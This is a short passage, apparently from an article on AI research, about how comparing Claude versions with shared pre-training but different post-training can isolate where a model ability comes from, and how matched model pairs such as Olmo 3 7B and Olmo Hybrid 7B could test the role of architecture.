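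Such a test could establish whether Claude has the ability, but explaining its origin would take more than one model. Lindsey had versions of Claude with the same pre-training but different post-training, so he could compare the effects of post-training without changing the architecture. To test the effect of architecture, a company would need a matched pair of models with different architectures, like Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B.
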